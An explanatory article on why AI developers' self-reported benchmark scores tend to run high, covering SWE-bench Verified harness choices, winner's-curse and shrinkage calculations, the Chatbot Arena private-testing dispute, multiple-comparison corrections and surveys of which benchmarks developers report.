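# Why self-run AI capability evaluations overstate results, and how to discount them

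## What a self-run capability evaluation is and where its choices lie

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as answer science questions, prove theorems or repair software. It is self-run when the model's developer designs it, runs it or reports the result. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish these results with each major model, in the launch announcement and in a system card, a long technical document about the model.

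Most of the results rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Running a model on a benchmark requires a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is the software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its commands, retries after errors and stops it at a limit. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together, under settings that somebody chose.

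### One test from start to finish

For about two years, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the changes that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that touched the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

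Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three people looking at each one. The screening removed 68.3% because the description was too vague, the tests could reject a valid fix, or something else was wrong. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the remainder.

One task that survived the screening concerns SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes when it receives the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and includes the few lines that trigger the crash. The model gets this report and the codebase from before the fix. In the original SWE-bench, the average codebase had 438,000 lines. The model looks through the files, works out the cause, edits the code and submits.

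The model has no access to the tests that decide whether it solved a task. Some of these tests failed before the human programmer's repair and passed after it. For the SymPy task, such a test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression. Other tests passed both before and after the repair, and they catch edits that break something else. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unsolved. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

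Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, solved 1.96% of the original set. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of the Verified set.

### The choices on the way

The 95.5% is an average over five trials at the highest setting for reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts. The benchmark prescribes neither the number of trials nor the effort setting. It also leaves open many other choices, which the research organisation Epoch AI lists for its own outside run in *SWE-bench Verified*. In the prompt, Epoch tells the model which tools it has and asks it not to modify the tests. The model may use up to 2 million tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes), plus 20 million that it rereads from a cache. It has no network access, and Epoch deletes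 the later history of each project so that the model cannot look up the human repair. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. In February 2026 it overhauled the harness, the environments and the token limits, and scores went up significantly.

These settings are all defensible, but a developer could also defend quite different ones. The table lists the main choices and what a developer would have to do to change each after seeing the results.

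| Choice | What the developer decides | Changing it after the results are in |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which tests appear in the announcement | Edit the report |
| Task subset | Which tasks to drop as broken | Recount |
| Model version | Which snapshot, safeguards and reasoning effort | Pick among versions already tested, or run again |
| Harness | Prompt, tools, retries, environment | Run again |
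| Attempts | One try, the average of several, or the best of several | Recount if the tries are on file, otherwise run again |
| Token budget | How much the model may read and write | Run again |
| Grading rule | What counts as correct, and who or what judges | Re-score the saved answers |
| Excluded runs | Whether crashed or suspect runs count | Recount |
| Rival models | Which competitors to show, and whose figures for them | Edit the report |

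So a developer can make all of these choices after running the model, unless it has committed to them beforehand, and most of them don't require running it again. A choice made that late may still be a good one. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying that models had seen the answers in training and that many of the tests were faulty. By September, Anthropic had also dropped the benchmark from the results table in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's reasons are sound, but both developers knew how their models were doing on the benchmark when they dropped it.

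Dropping tasks usually has little effect on the score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set would be between 66.8% (if it failed all 23 missing tasks) and 71.4% (if it solved them all). The true effect is probably much smaller than either extreme. Epoch checked its own 16 excluded tasks against another set of runs and found a difference of 0.1 percentage points for one model.

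The harness can matter far more. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. Part of that range reflects elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability, so a low score from a poor harness is no more accurate than a high score from a good one.

The most important thing to know about attempts is whether a score is pass@1 or pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of about 97%. Some harnesses also generate several solutions and submit the one that looks best, which yields one answer per task but isn't a single attempt in the ordinary sense.

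The model version being tested includes any safeguards applied to it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 taking over in about a fifth of Fable 5's trials. Anthropic published both scores, but most customers could only buy Fable 5, so the lower score was the relevant one for them.

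SWE-bench Verified has a fixed grading rule, but many benchmarks leave some grading choices to the evaluator. DRACO, a test of research reports, uses a second AI model as judge. Its original main judge is no longer available, so Anthropic substituted one of its own models and warned that the choice of judge can change scores by 10 to 25 points. Evaluators also choose how to handle failed runs. If the connection to the model breaks halfway through a task, they can count it as a failure or try again. Epoch counted these runs as failures when it compared companies that host models, but it retries them for the scores on its public website.

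### Why the choices lean upward

Developers use benchmark scores partly as advertising. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it put a table comparing the model with its competitors on the same page as the price. The developer profits from a high score, but it is also the natural party to run the test because it knows the model best and has it first. This is enough to bias the results without anyone intending it. An engineer who sees a disappointing score looks for a bug and often finds a real one, such as a tool that misfires or a time limit that cuts off good work. The engineer has less reason to look when the score is pleasing. Each fix is legitimate, but the errors that remain will tend to be ones that raise the score.

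The safety researcher Lawrence Chan also writes, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception, because measuring a model's performance is hard. He says that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, and he attributes the exaggeration to the headlines built on them.

Developers also sometimes forgo a higher score. On FrontierCode, a programming test that penalises edits outside the scope of the task, Fable 5.1 did worse at high effort than at medium effort. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief helped, but reported the scores without it to keep the official test unchanged. Developers can also have an incentive to report low scores, as on tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Chan criticises OpenAI for using a statistical correction in one such study that turned a significant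 effect of GPT-4 into an insignificant one.

### Four questions to bring to a score

Whether a score is too high depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. At minimum, a reader may want to know whether rerunning the same test would give the same score. For recent models on well-maintained benchmarks, the scores can be close. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.1 measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81% with one harness and effort setting, and Anthropic got 83% with the same configuration on its own machines.

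Repeating an evaluation on the same tasks does not show whether the model would do as well on new tasks of the same kind. The chance error in a score is expressed as a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, with one try at each, the standard error is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. This describes the luck of which 500 tasks were drawn, and it assumes that they are a fair sample. Anthropic's September card reports results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks. For two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Running the same 70 tasks again would therefore change the score little, but 70 new tasks might change it a good deal. The standard error was 3.5 to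 4.5 points despite ten or more trials per task.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also not a random sample of programming work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of them come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half date from 2020 or earlier. Human annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. This matters for a third question, whether the model would do as well in real work. A working programmer deals with vague requests, private code and colleagues who care about style, and hidden tests check none of that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes that had passed the tests. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected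 many of these fixes.

Finally, a reader may want to know whether the model is better than a rival. The absolute score hardly matters for this if both models were tested the same way, but often they were not. Anthropic took its competitors' scores mainly from the competitors' system cards and public leaderboards, so the harness and settings could differ between models. Chan gives an older example. OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and compared its score of 88.7% with those of models that had not reasoned this way. That score was correct, but the right one for the comparison was the 87.2% that GPT-4o scored under the rivals' conditions.

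A score may therefore be overstated for one purpose but not for another. If a lenient judge adds ten points to every model on a benchmark, the scores are too high as a forecast of real work but still good as a ranking. DRACO similarly reports that changing the judge shifted the scores but kept the order of the systems. Readers have to work out the discount, the amount by which they should lower a reported score, for a stated purpose.

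### Four sources of overstatement

Selection means choosing what to report after seeing the results. Evaluators can select among benchmarks, model versions, settings or repeated runs, and the resulting rise in the score is the selection effect. When they report the best of several noisy runs, part of that score is luck, so an exact repeat of the test will tend to score lower.

Harness and scoring choices are the settings around the model and the rule that converts its attempts into a score. A harness tuned to one benchmark may raise the score there without helping users who have different tools. The score is usually repeatable under the same settings, but readers can be misled if they apply it to other conditions or compare it with a rival's score from a simpler setup.

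Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its bug reports and their fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes models from three companies reproducing parts of them from memory. A contaminated score can be perfectly repeatable, but it doesn't predict performance on new tasks. It also distorts a comparison when one model was trained on more of the test than the other.

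Grading errors occur when the test accepts a wrong answer. The hidden tests for a bug fix cover only what their writers thought of, so a model's edit can pass them all while leaving part of the fault in place or adding a new one. Tests can also reject correct fixes, which makes the published score too low.

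## Why the best of several results is too high

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one once and publishes the highest score. That score will probably be too high, even though the developer measured it correctly, because the top-scoring variant probably had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

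### The size of the effect

Let T be the true score of the variants, meaning the score each would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and let σ be the standard error of one test. Each observed score is then T plus σ times a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is T plus σ times the largest of the N draws. On average it exceeds the truth by

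σ · m(N),

where m(N) is the average size of the largest of N draws. The largest draw falls below a value x only if all N draws do, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single draw. The mean of that distribution is 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.25 for N = 50.

If a model solves 75% of 500 tasks, σ is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The best of ten equally good variants will therefore score about 3 points too high on average. The table gives the excess for other numbers of variants.

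| Variants tested | m(N) | Excess in points, independent errors | Excess in points, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The excess grows slowly, so a developer that tests five variants already gets about half the boost of one that tests fifty.

The last column is usually the more realistic one, because developers run all their variants on the same questions. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, every variant scores too high. Suppose the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which variant wins. Selection acts only on the separate part, which reduces the excess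 to σ · m(N) · √(1 − ρ). The shared part still makes the score uncertain, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

The same formula applies when a developer reruns one model on the same tasks and keeps the best run. Suppose the model averages 75% on the 500 tasks, with a 90% chance of solving each easy task and a 10% chance of solving each hard one. The correlation between two runs is then about 0.52, and the best score from ten runs is about 2.1 points too high.

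In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the excess on real leaderboards, where the correlations vary and the entries aren't equally good. Their SWE-bench Verified data covers 173 entries, each a model with its harness. They drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, ranked all the entries again and measured how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average down to allow for the smaller sample. The correction lowered the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

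If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the formula would have given an excess of about 4.9 points. The correction is only 0.9 points because most entries are too far behind to come first by luck and the leaders all answered the same questions. Even so, it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two benchmarks with 50 tasks had corrections above 3 points, while the one with 988 tasks had the smallest correction. For a given group of closely matched models, the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues also checked the method by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's score fell by 2.4 points on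 average, and the correction predicted all but 0.7 points of that drop.

These corrections only account for entries that appear on the leaderboard. A team that tried twenty configurations and submitted the best one counts as a single entry, so its score is still inflated by picking the best of twenty.

### Luck and real improvement

Variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the best score selects for quality as well as luck. A reader who subtracts σ · m(N) will therefore subtract too much.

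Suppose the true scores of the variants are spread around their mean with variance τ², and each test adds a chance error with variance σ². If both follow the normal distribution, the best estimate of the winner's true score is

mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (best observed score − mean).

The fraction in brackets is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences. If the variants are identical, τ² is zero and the winner's whole lead over the mean is luck. If their real differences are much larger than the test's error, the fraction is close to 1 and nearly all of the lead is real. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls an extreme result back towards the average. When the variants share questions, σ²(1 − ρ), the part of the error that is separate for each variant, replaces σ².

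For example, suppose a developer tests ten variants on 500 tasks. Their scores average 75%, with a best score of 79% and a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The observed variance is about 7.8. If the errors are independent, chance accounts for about 3.8 of this, and real differences between the variants account for the other 4, a fraction of 0.52. The best variant's expected true score is therefore about 77.1%, so roughly half its lead over the average will probably disappear on new tasks.

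The next table shows how the balance changes with the real spread, again for the best of ten on 500 tasks at 75%.

| Real spread τ, in points | Winner's average lead over the mean | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.3 |

Readers can't do this calculation if a developer publishes only the best variant's score, because the calculation requires the average and spread of all the variants' scores.

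In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) roughly separate luck from real improvement. They used automatic tuning to produce a shortlist of prompts for each of eleven models with publicly available parameters, then scored the prompts on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A developer who picked the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions would have reported a result 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

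Only part of that gap is luck. The reference value comes from a rule that chooses almost evenly among the shortlisted prompts, so a prompt that really is better than the others will also score above it. Zhang and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, in which they picked the best prompt on half the questions, scored it on the other half and averaged over ten such splits. The usual method of picking and scoring on the same questions gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher in all four combinations of subject and tuning method. This difference is a better estimate of the luck, though it may be slightly too high, because choosing with only half the questions will sometimes lead to a worse prompt.

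### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about selection in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena (now Arena), which runs the site, converts the votes into a rating for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 51.6%.

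Developers could test unreleased models on LMArena under code names, and the site published a rating only if the developer released the model. To measure how much of this testing went on, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, ran a script from January to March 2025 that collected 5,864 pairings and asked the models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Meta then made one model's result public, which ranked second, but it released a different version for people to use.

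Singh and colleagues couldn't see the ratings of the private variants, so they don't know how Meta chose among them or how much it gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulating a developer that tests many variants with an average rating of 1200 and keeps the best. The paper's summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, but its main text and appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The smaller figure fits the worked example in the appendix, and the larger one is probably left over from an earlier draft.

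They also ran a small experiment on the site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15, so it is consistent with chance alone. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

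LMArena disputed the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades after release because users keep sending new requests and casting new votes. In a separate technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena mainly objected that the simulated variants differ in real quality. The simulated gain therefore mixes luck with the benefit of finding a better model, and LMArena considers finding the better model part of a benchmark's job.

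The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are closer than their headline figures. In its appendix, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives an excess of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. It approximates m(N) as √(2 ln N), which is too high for small N. The exact multiplier gives about 14 points, fairly close to LMArena's 11.

Most of the disagreement is about variants that really differ. In another example from the appendix, the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the chance error is about 6. The best of 50 variants would then score about 47 points above the average. By the shrinkage formula, about 43 of those points would be real and 4 would be luck. LMArena is therefore right that the simulation mostly shows the benefit of choosing a better model. But the size of that benefit depends on the assumed 20-point spread, and nobody outside the companies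 knows the actual one.

Even a real lead on Chatbot Arena shows only what its voters like. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do well there. A developer that picks the highest-rated of 27 variants may get the one that suits voters best, which may be no better at anything else. The developer also gains an advantage over a rival that submitted only one model. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues reply that in practice only a few companies seemed to know.

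Private testing also gives a developer more of the users' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and found relative gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on Chatbot Arena. The objection is fair, but the extra data could still help there.

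On this evidence, *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that some companies privately tested many variants and that the rules let them publish only the best, but not that any of them gained 50 or 100 points that way. LMArena makes a good case that luck adds little once a model has thousands of votes. But its argument about fresh votes applies only to luck, because new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to voters' preferences.

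That argument also doesn't apply to an ordinary benchmark. If LMArena keeps the old votes in the calculation, another 3,000 votes after release will cut an 11-point excess to about 5.5, and further votes will cut it more. The score in a system card comes from a fixed set of tasks, so any luck in it at publication remains.

LMArena has since changed its rules. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), keeps the label until "enough" fresh votes arrive and still allows several private variants. It doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer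 tested. Willison had asked for that number and for the scores of the unreleased variants.

### Choices that nobody counts

The formulas need a value for N. In the Arena case, somebody could at least count the code names, but developers also make many smaller choices that leave no such trace.

Psychologists ran into this problem before AI developers did. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants if the first result wasn't significant, adjust for the participants' sex and leave out one of three conditions. Each choice is common and easy to defend. A researcher who used all four would find a significant effect in about 61% of the experiments, when the rate should have been 5%. The three researchers also used the same kind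 of freedom with real data to "show" that listening to the Beatles song *When I'm Sixty-Four* makes people almost a year and a half younger.

They attributed this to researchers wanting a significant result and often having no clear rule for such decisions, rather than to fraud. In their account, researchers find a reason to prefer the option that gives them a significant result, and the reason may be quite sincere.

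Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that a result can be biased even if the researcher ran only one analysis, because different data might have led them to choose a different one. If a surprising result would have led to different exclusions or a different comparison, the standard calculation of chance error no longer holds. Gelman and Loken prefer this description to "fishing" or "p-hacking" because those words suggest that somebody tried many analyses on purpose.

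An engineer who looks for bugs mainly after disappointing scores creates the same kind of bias. For example, a developer expects a certain score, and that expectation is exactly right. If the first run reaches that score, the developer publishes it. If the run falls short, the developer looks for a problem, changes a setting that makes no difference, runs the test again and publishes the second score whatever it is. With independent errors, the published score is too high by 0.4σ on average, or about 0.8 points on 500 tasks at 75%. This bias exists even though, in half of all cases, the developer will have run the test only once and can truthfully say so.

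A reader needs to know both how many runs a developer did and what the developer would have done after a different result. The developer may not know the latter itself unless it wrote down a plan beforehand, as in preregistration.

### Corrections for multiple comparisons

Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 independent benchmarks, using the usual two-sided 5% threshold for significance. There is about a 40% chance that its own model will come out significantly ahead on at least one of them. An announcement that mentions only that benchmark would look convincing. There are standard ways to correct for multiple comparisons, but they require knowing how many were made.

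The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result is significant only if its p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference) is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings to at most 5%, but it misses many real differences.

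Holm's method protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni's does and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, the second with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, where k is the number of comparisons. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so Holm's method counts the first two results as significant, while Bonferroni's would count only the first.

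Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use this correction in a study of how to combine many benchmarks into one ranking of models. Adding more benchmarks to a set of ten improved their predictions of how models would rank on held-out benchmarks. This improvement remained statistically significant after the correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.013 in the stricter of their two analyses. Some differences between methods of combining the scores were no longer significant after the correction.

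Zhang and colleagues use another method to compare several models at several tuning budgets. They repeatedly give the questions random weights, using the same weights for every model and budget, and each time record the largest deviation across all the results. They use these deviations to set the width of error bands that hold for all the results at once. These bands can be narrower than Bonferroni's because the method accounts for correlations between the results.

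The Bonferroni and Holm corrections help a reader decide whether a difference is real, but they don't lower the winning score, so a reader who wants to know how good the winner is still has to shrink that score. Both corrections also depend on an honest count of the variants tested. For a claim that the best of ten variants beats a fixed rival, Bonferroni raises the required lead from about 2.0 to 2.8 standard errors, but a reader can apply this only if the developer discloses the other nine.

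## Surveys of which benchmarks, tasks and comparisons developers report

Researchers have counted the results that developers publish in launch announcements and in the technical reports that accompany new models. Outsiders can't count the results that a developer leaves out.

### Benchmarks in launch announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks in 139 model releases from 2025. They chose 11 developers based on their models' performance on Chatbot Arena and a list of notable models in Stanford University's annual AI Index report. The developers include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, four Chinese developers and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

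For each release, they read the main announcement and noted every benchmark it mentioned. They merged variants of the same benchmark and, for the analysis, counted different sizes of a model as one release. This gave 231 benchmarks. Of the 139 releases, 27 mentioned none.

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of just one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most common, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Readers comparing two new models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

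The first two percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. They give a benchmark that appeared once the same weight as AIME 2025, which readers are far more likely to come across. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. The survey also covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and there is no reason to test all of these on the same benchmarks.

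Baack and colleagues also compared how developers describe a benchmark with what its creators say it measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the releases presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Changing the label lets a developer use the same score to support different claims.

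Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and about half of these came out in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A developer can fill its own test with tasks that suit its model, but it may also build one because the existing tests are too easy or faulty. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tasks, and its rivals then adopted it.

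The survey leaves out system cards, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may still appear in the system card. It also can't include tests that a developer ran but never published. A developer that ran 12 benchmarks and reported 10 therefore looks the same as one that ran 60 and reported 10, although the second had far more opportunity to pick favourable results. The survey shows that developers have plenty of opportunity to choose which results to report, but not how much any of them raised its scores by doing so.

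### Why developers leave benchmarks out

Developers often omit a benchmark because it has become too easy. When all the best models score above 90%, the test can barely separate them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian models in the study do best on these two benchmarks, but the missing scores are not evidence that GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 would do badly on them. The study adds that developers may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

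Outside testers drop easy benchmarks too. Vals AI, which tests other companies' models, no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new releases because scores are so close to the maximum. Developers may also withhold details for security. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests this as one reason they publish few sample questions from their tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

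There is also some testimony of deliberate selection. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the Llama 4 launch results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could then be correct for the model tested, even though no single model had achieved them all. The quotation includes no estimate of how much this raised the scores.

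*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of selection in the scores themselves. It used a statistical model to combine results from many benchmarks into one estimate of each AI model's capability. If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they report, or report only the flattering ones, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. To test this, it compared estimates based on 9 benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported against estimates based on 10 that none had reported. It found no statistically significant evidence of tuning or selective reporting.

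This result is somewhat reassuring, but with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also counts a benchmark as reported if any leading developer has reported it once. Suppose one developer reports only benchmark A, where its model is strong, and another reports only benchmark B for the same reason. Both benchmarks go in the reported group, and comparing it with the unreported group may show nothing unusual.

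Readers can protect themselves a little by ignoring benchmarks that only one developer reports. To choose which prominent benchmarks to check for faults, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, took the main results tables from five recent releases and kept only the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. This method can't identify benchmarks that every developer has left out.

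### Missing tasks

Developers can also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. If they say how many they left out, a reader can work out the largest effect this could have had on the score.

OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) says that the company ran a fixed set of 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and left out 23 that wouldn't run on its internal infrastructure. OpenAI gives o3's score as 69.1% in its announcement of GPT-5 for developers. That corresponds to about 329.6 solved tasks, which needn't be a whole number if the score is an average of several runs. If o3 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be

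329.6 / 500 = 65.9%.

If it had solved them all, the score would be

(329.6 + 23) / 500 = 70.5%.

The full score therefore lies between about 65.9% and 70.5%. OpenAI calculated the lower bound itself for another model, GPT-4.1, and reported in its announcement that the model's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures.

Neither extreme is likely. If o3 could solve half of the missing tasks, its full score would be 68.2%, less than a point below the published one. There is also little reason to think the missing tasks are unusually hard for a model. Epoch AI says the tasks it had to exclude typically needed network access or came with incompatible software. OpenAI describes its missing tasks as ones whose solutions didn't run or reliably pass on its machines. That criterion depends on the task and the machine, so it gives OpenAI no opportunity to choose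 tasks by how o3 did on them.

The missing tasks could change a ranking, depending on which tasks the other model ran. If another model was tested on all 500 tasks and scored between 65.9% and 70.5%, the published figures can't establish which model is better on the full benchmark. A model that scored 68% would appear to be behind o3, but would actually be ahead if o3 could solve fewer than 11 of the 23 missing tasks. Such mismatches did occur, according to Epoch AI, which reports that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

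If the same 23 tasks are left out for two models, including them can change the order only if the leader is ahead by fewer than 23 solved tasks, or about 4.8 percentage points on the remaining 477. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, also with 23 tasks missing, and was 5.8 points ahead of o3, so no result on those tasks could reverse the order. This would hold even if the missing tasks had been different for each model, because GPT-5's lowest possible score on all 500 tasks (71.5%) is above o3's highest.

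The leading models are now much closer together. In September 2026, Vals AI ranked Claude Opus 5 first on SWE-bench Verified with 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2%. The gap between first and third was four tasks. Excluding just five tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved and GPT-5.6 Sol failed would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, so a few exclusions that nobody would have noticed in 2025 could now decide which company can advertise the better score.

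### Scores for rival models

A developer that wants to show its model beating others can test those models itself or copy their scores from their developers' reports. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined how often developers do each in technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Türkoğlu started from the 171 language-model designs in Transformers, a widely used code library from Hugging Face. The library's documentation linked to 64 suitable reports, and Türkoğlu drew 40 of them at random, keeping the mix of years roughly the same. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each report separately and answered the same questions about it. They had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation, and a script checked that the quotation appeared in the report. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements.

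The table shows the results that bear on comparisons, along with how often the first two models agreed.

| What the report does | Reports, out of 40 | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs the rival models under one setup | 8 | 85% | 0.77 |
| Copies some or all of the rivals' scores | 22 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Includes an evaluation by a third party | 8 | 93% | 0.75 |
| States more than one training run, or the spread across runs | 4 | 95% | 0.78 |

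Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters here because most reports contain no third-party evaluation, so two coders who both usually answered "no" would agree about 70% of the time by chance.

Values between 0.73 and 0.78 are fairly good, but they measure consistency rather than accuracy. Two language models can misread a passage in the same way, and the script confirms only that the passage exists. No human had checked the coding when Türkoğlu published the results.

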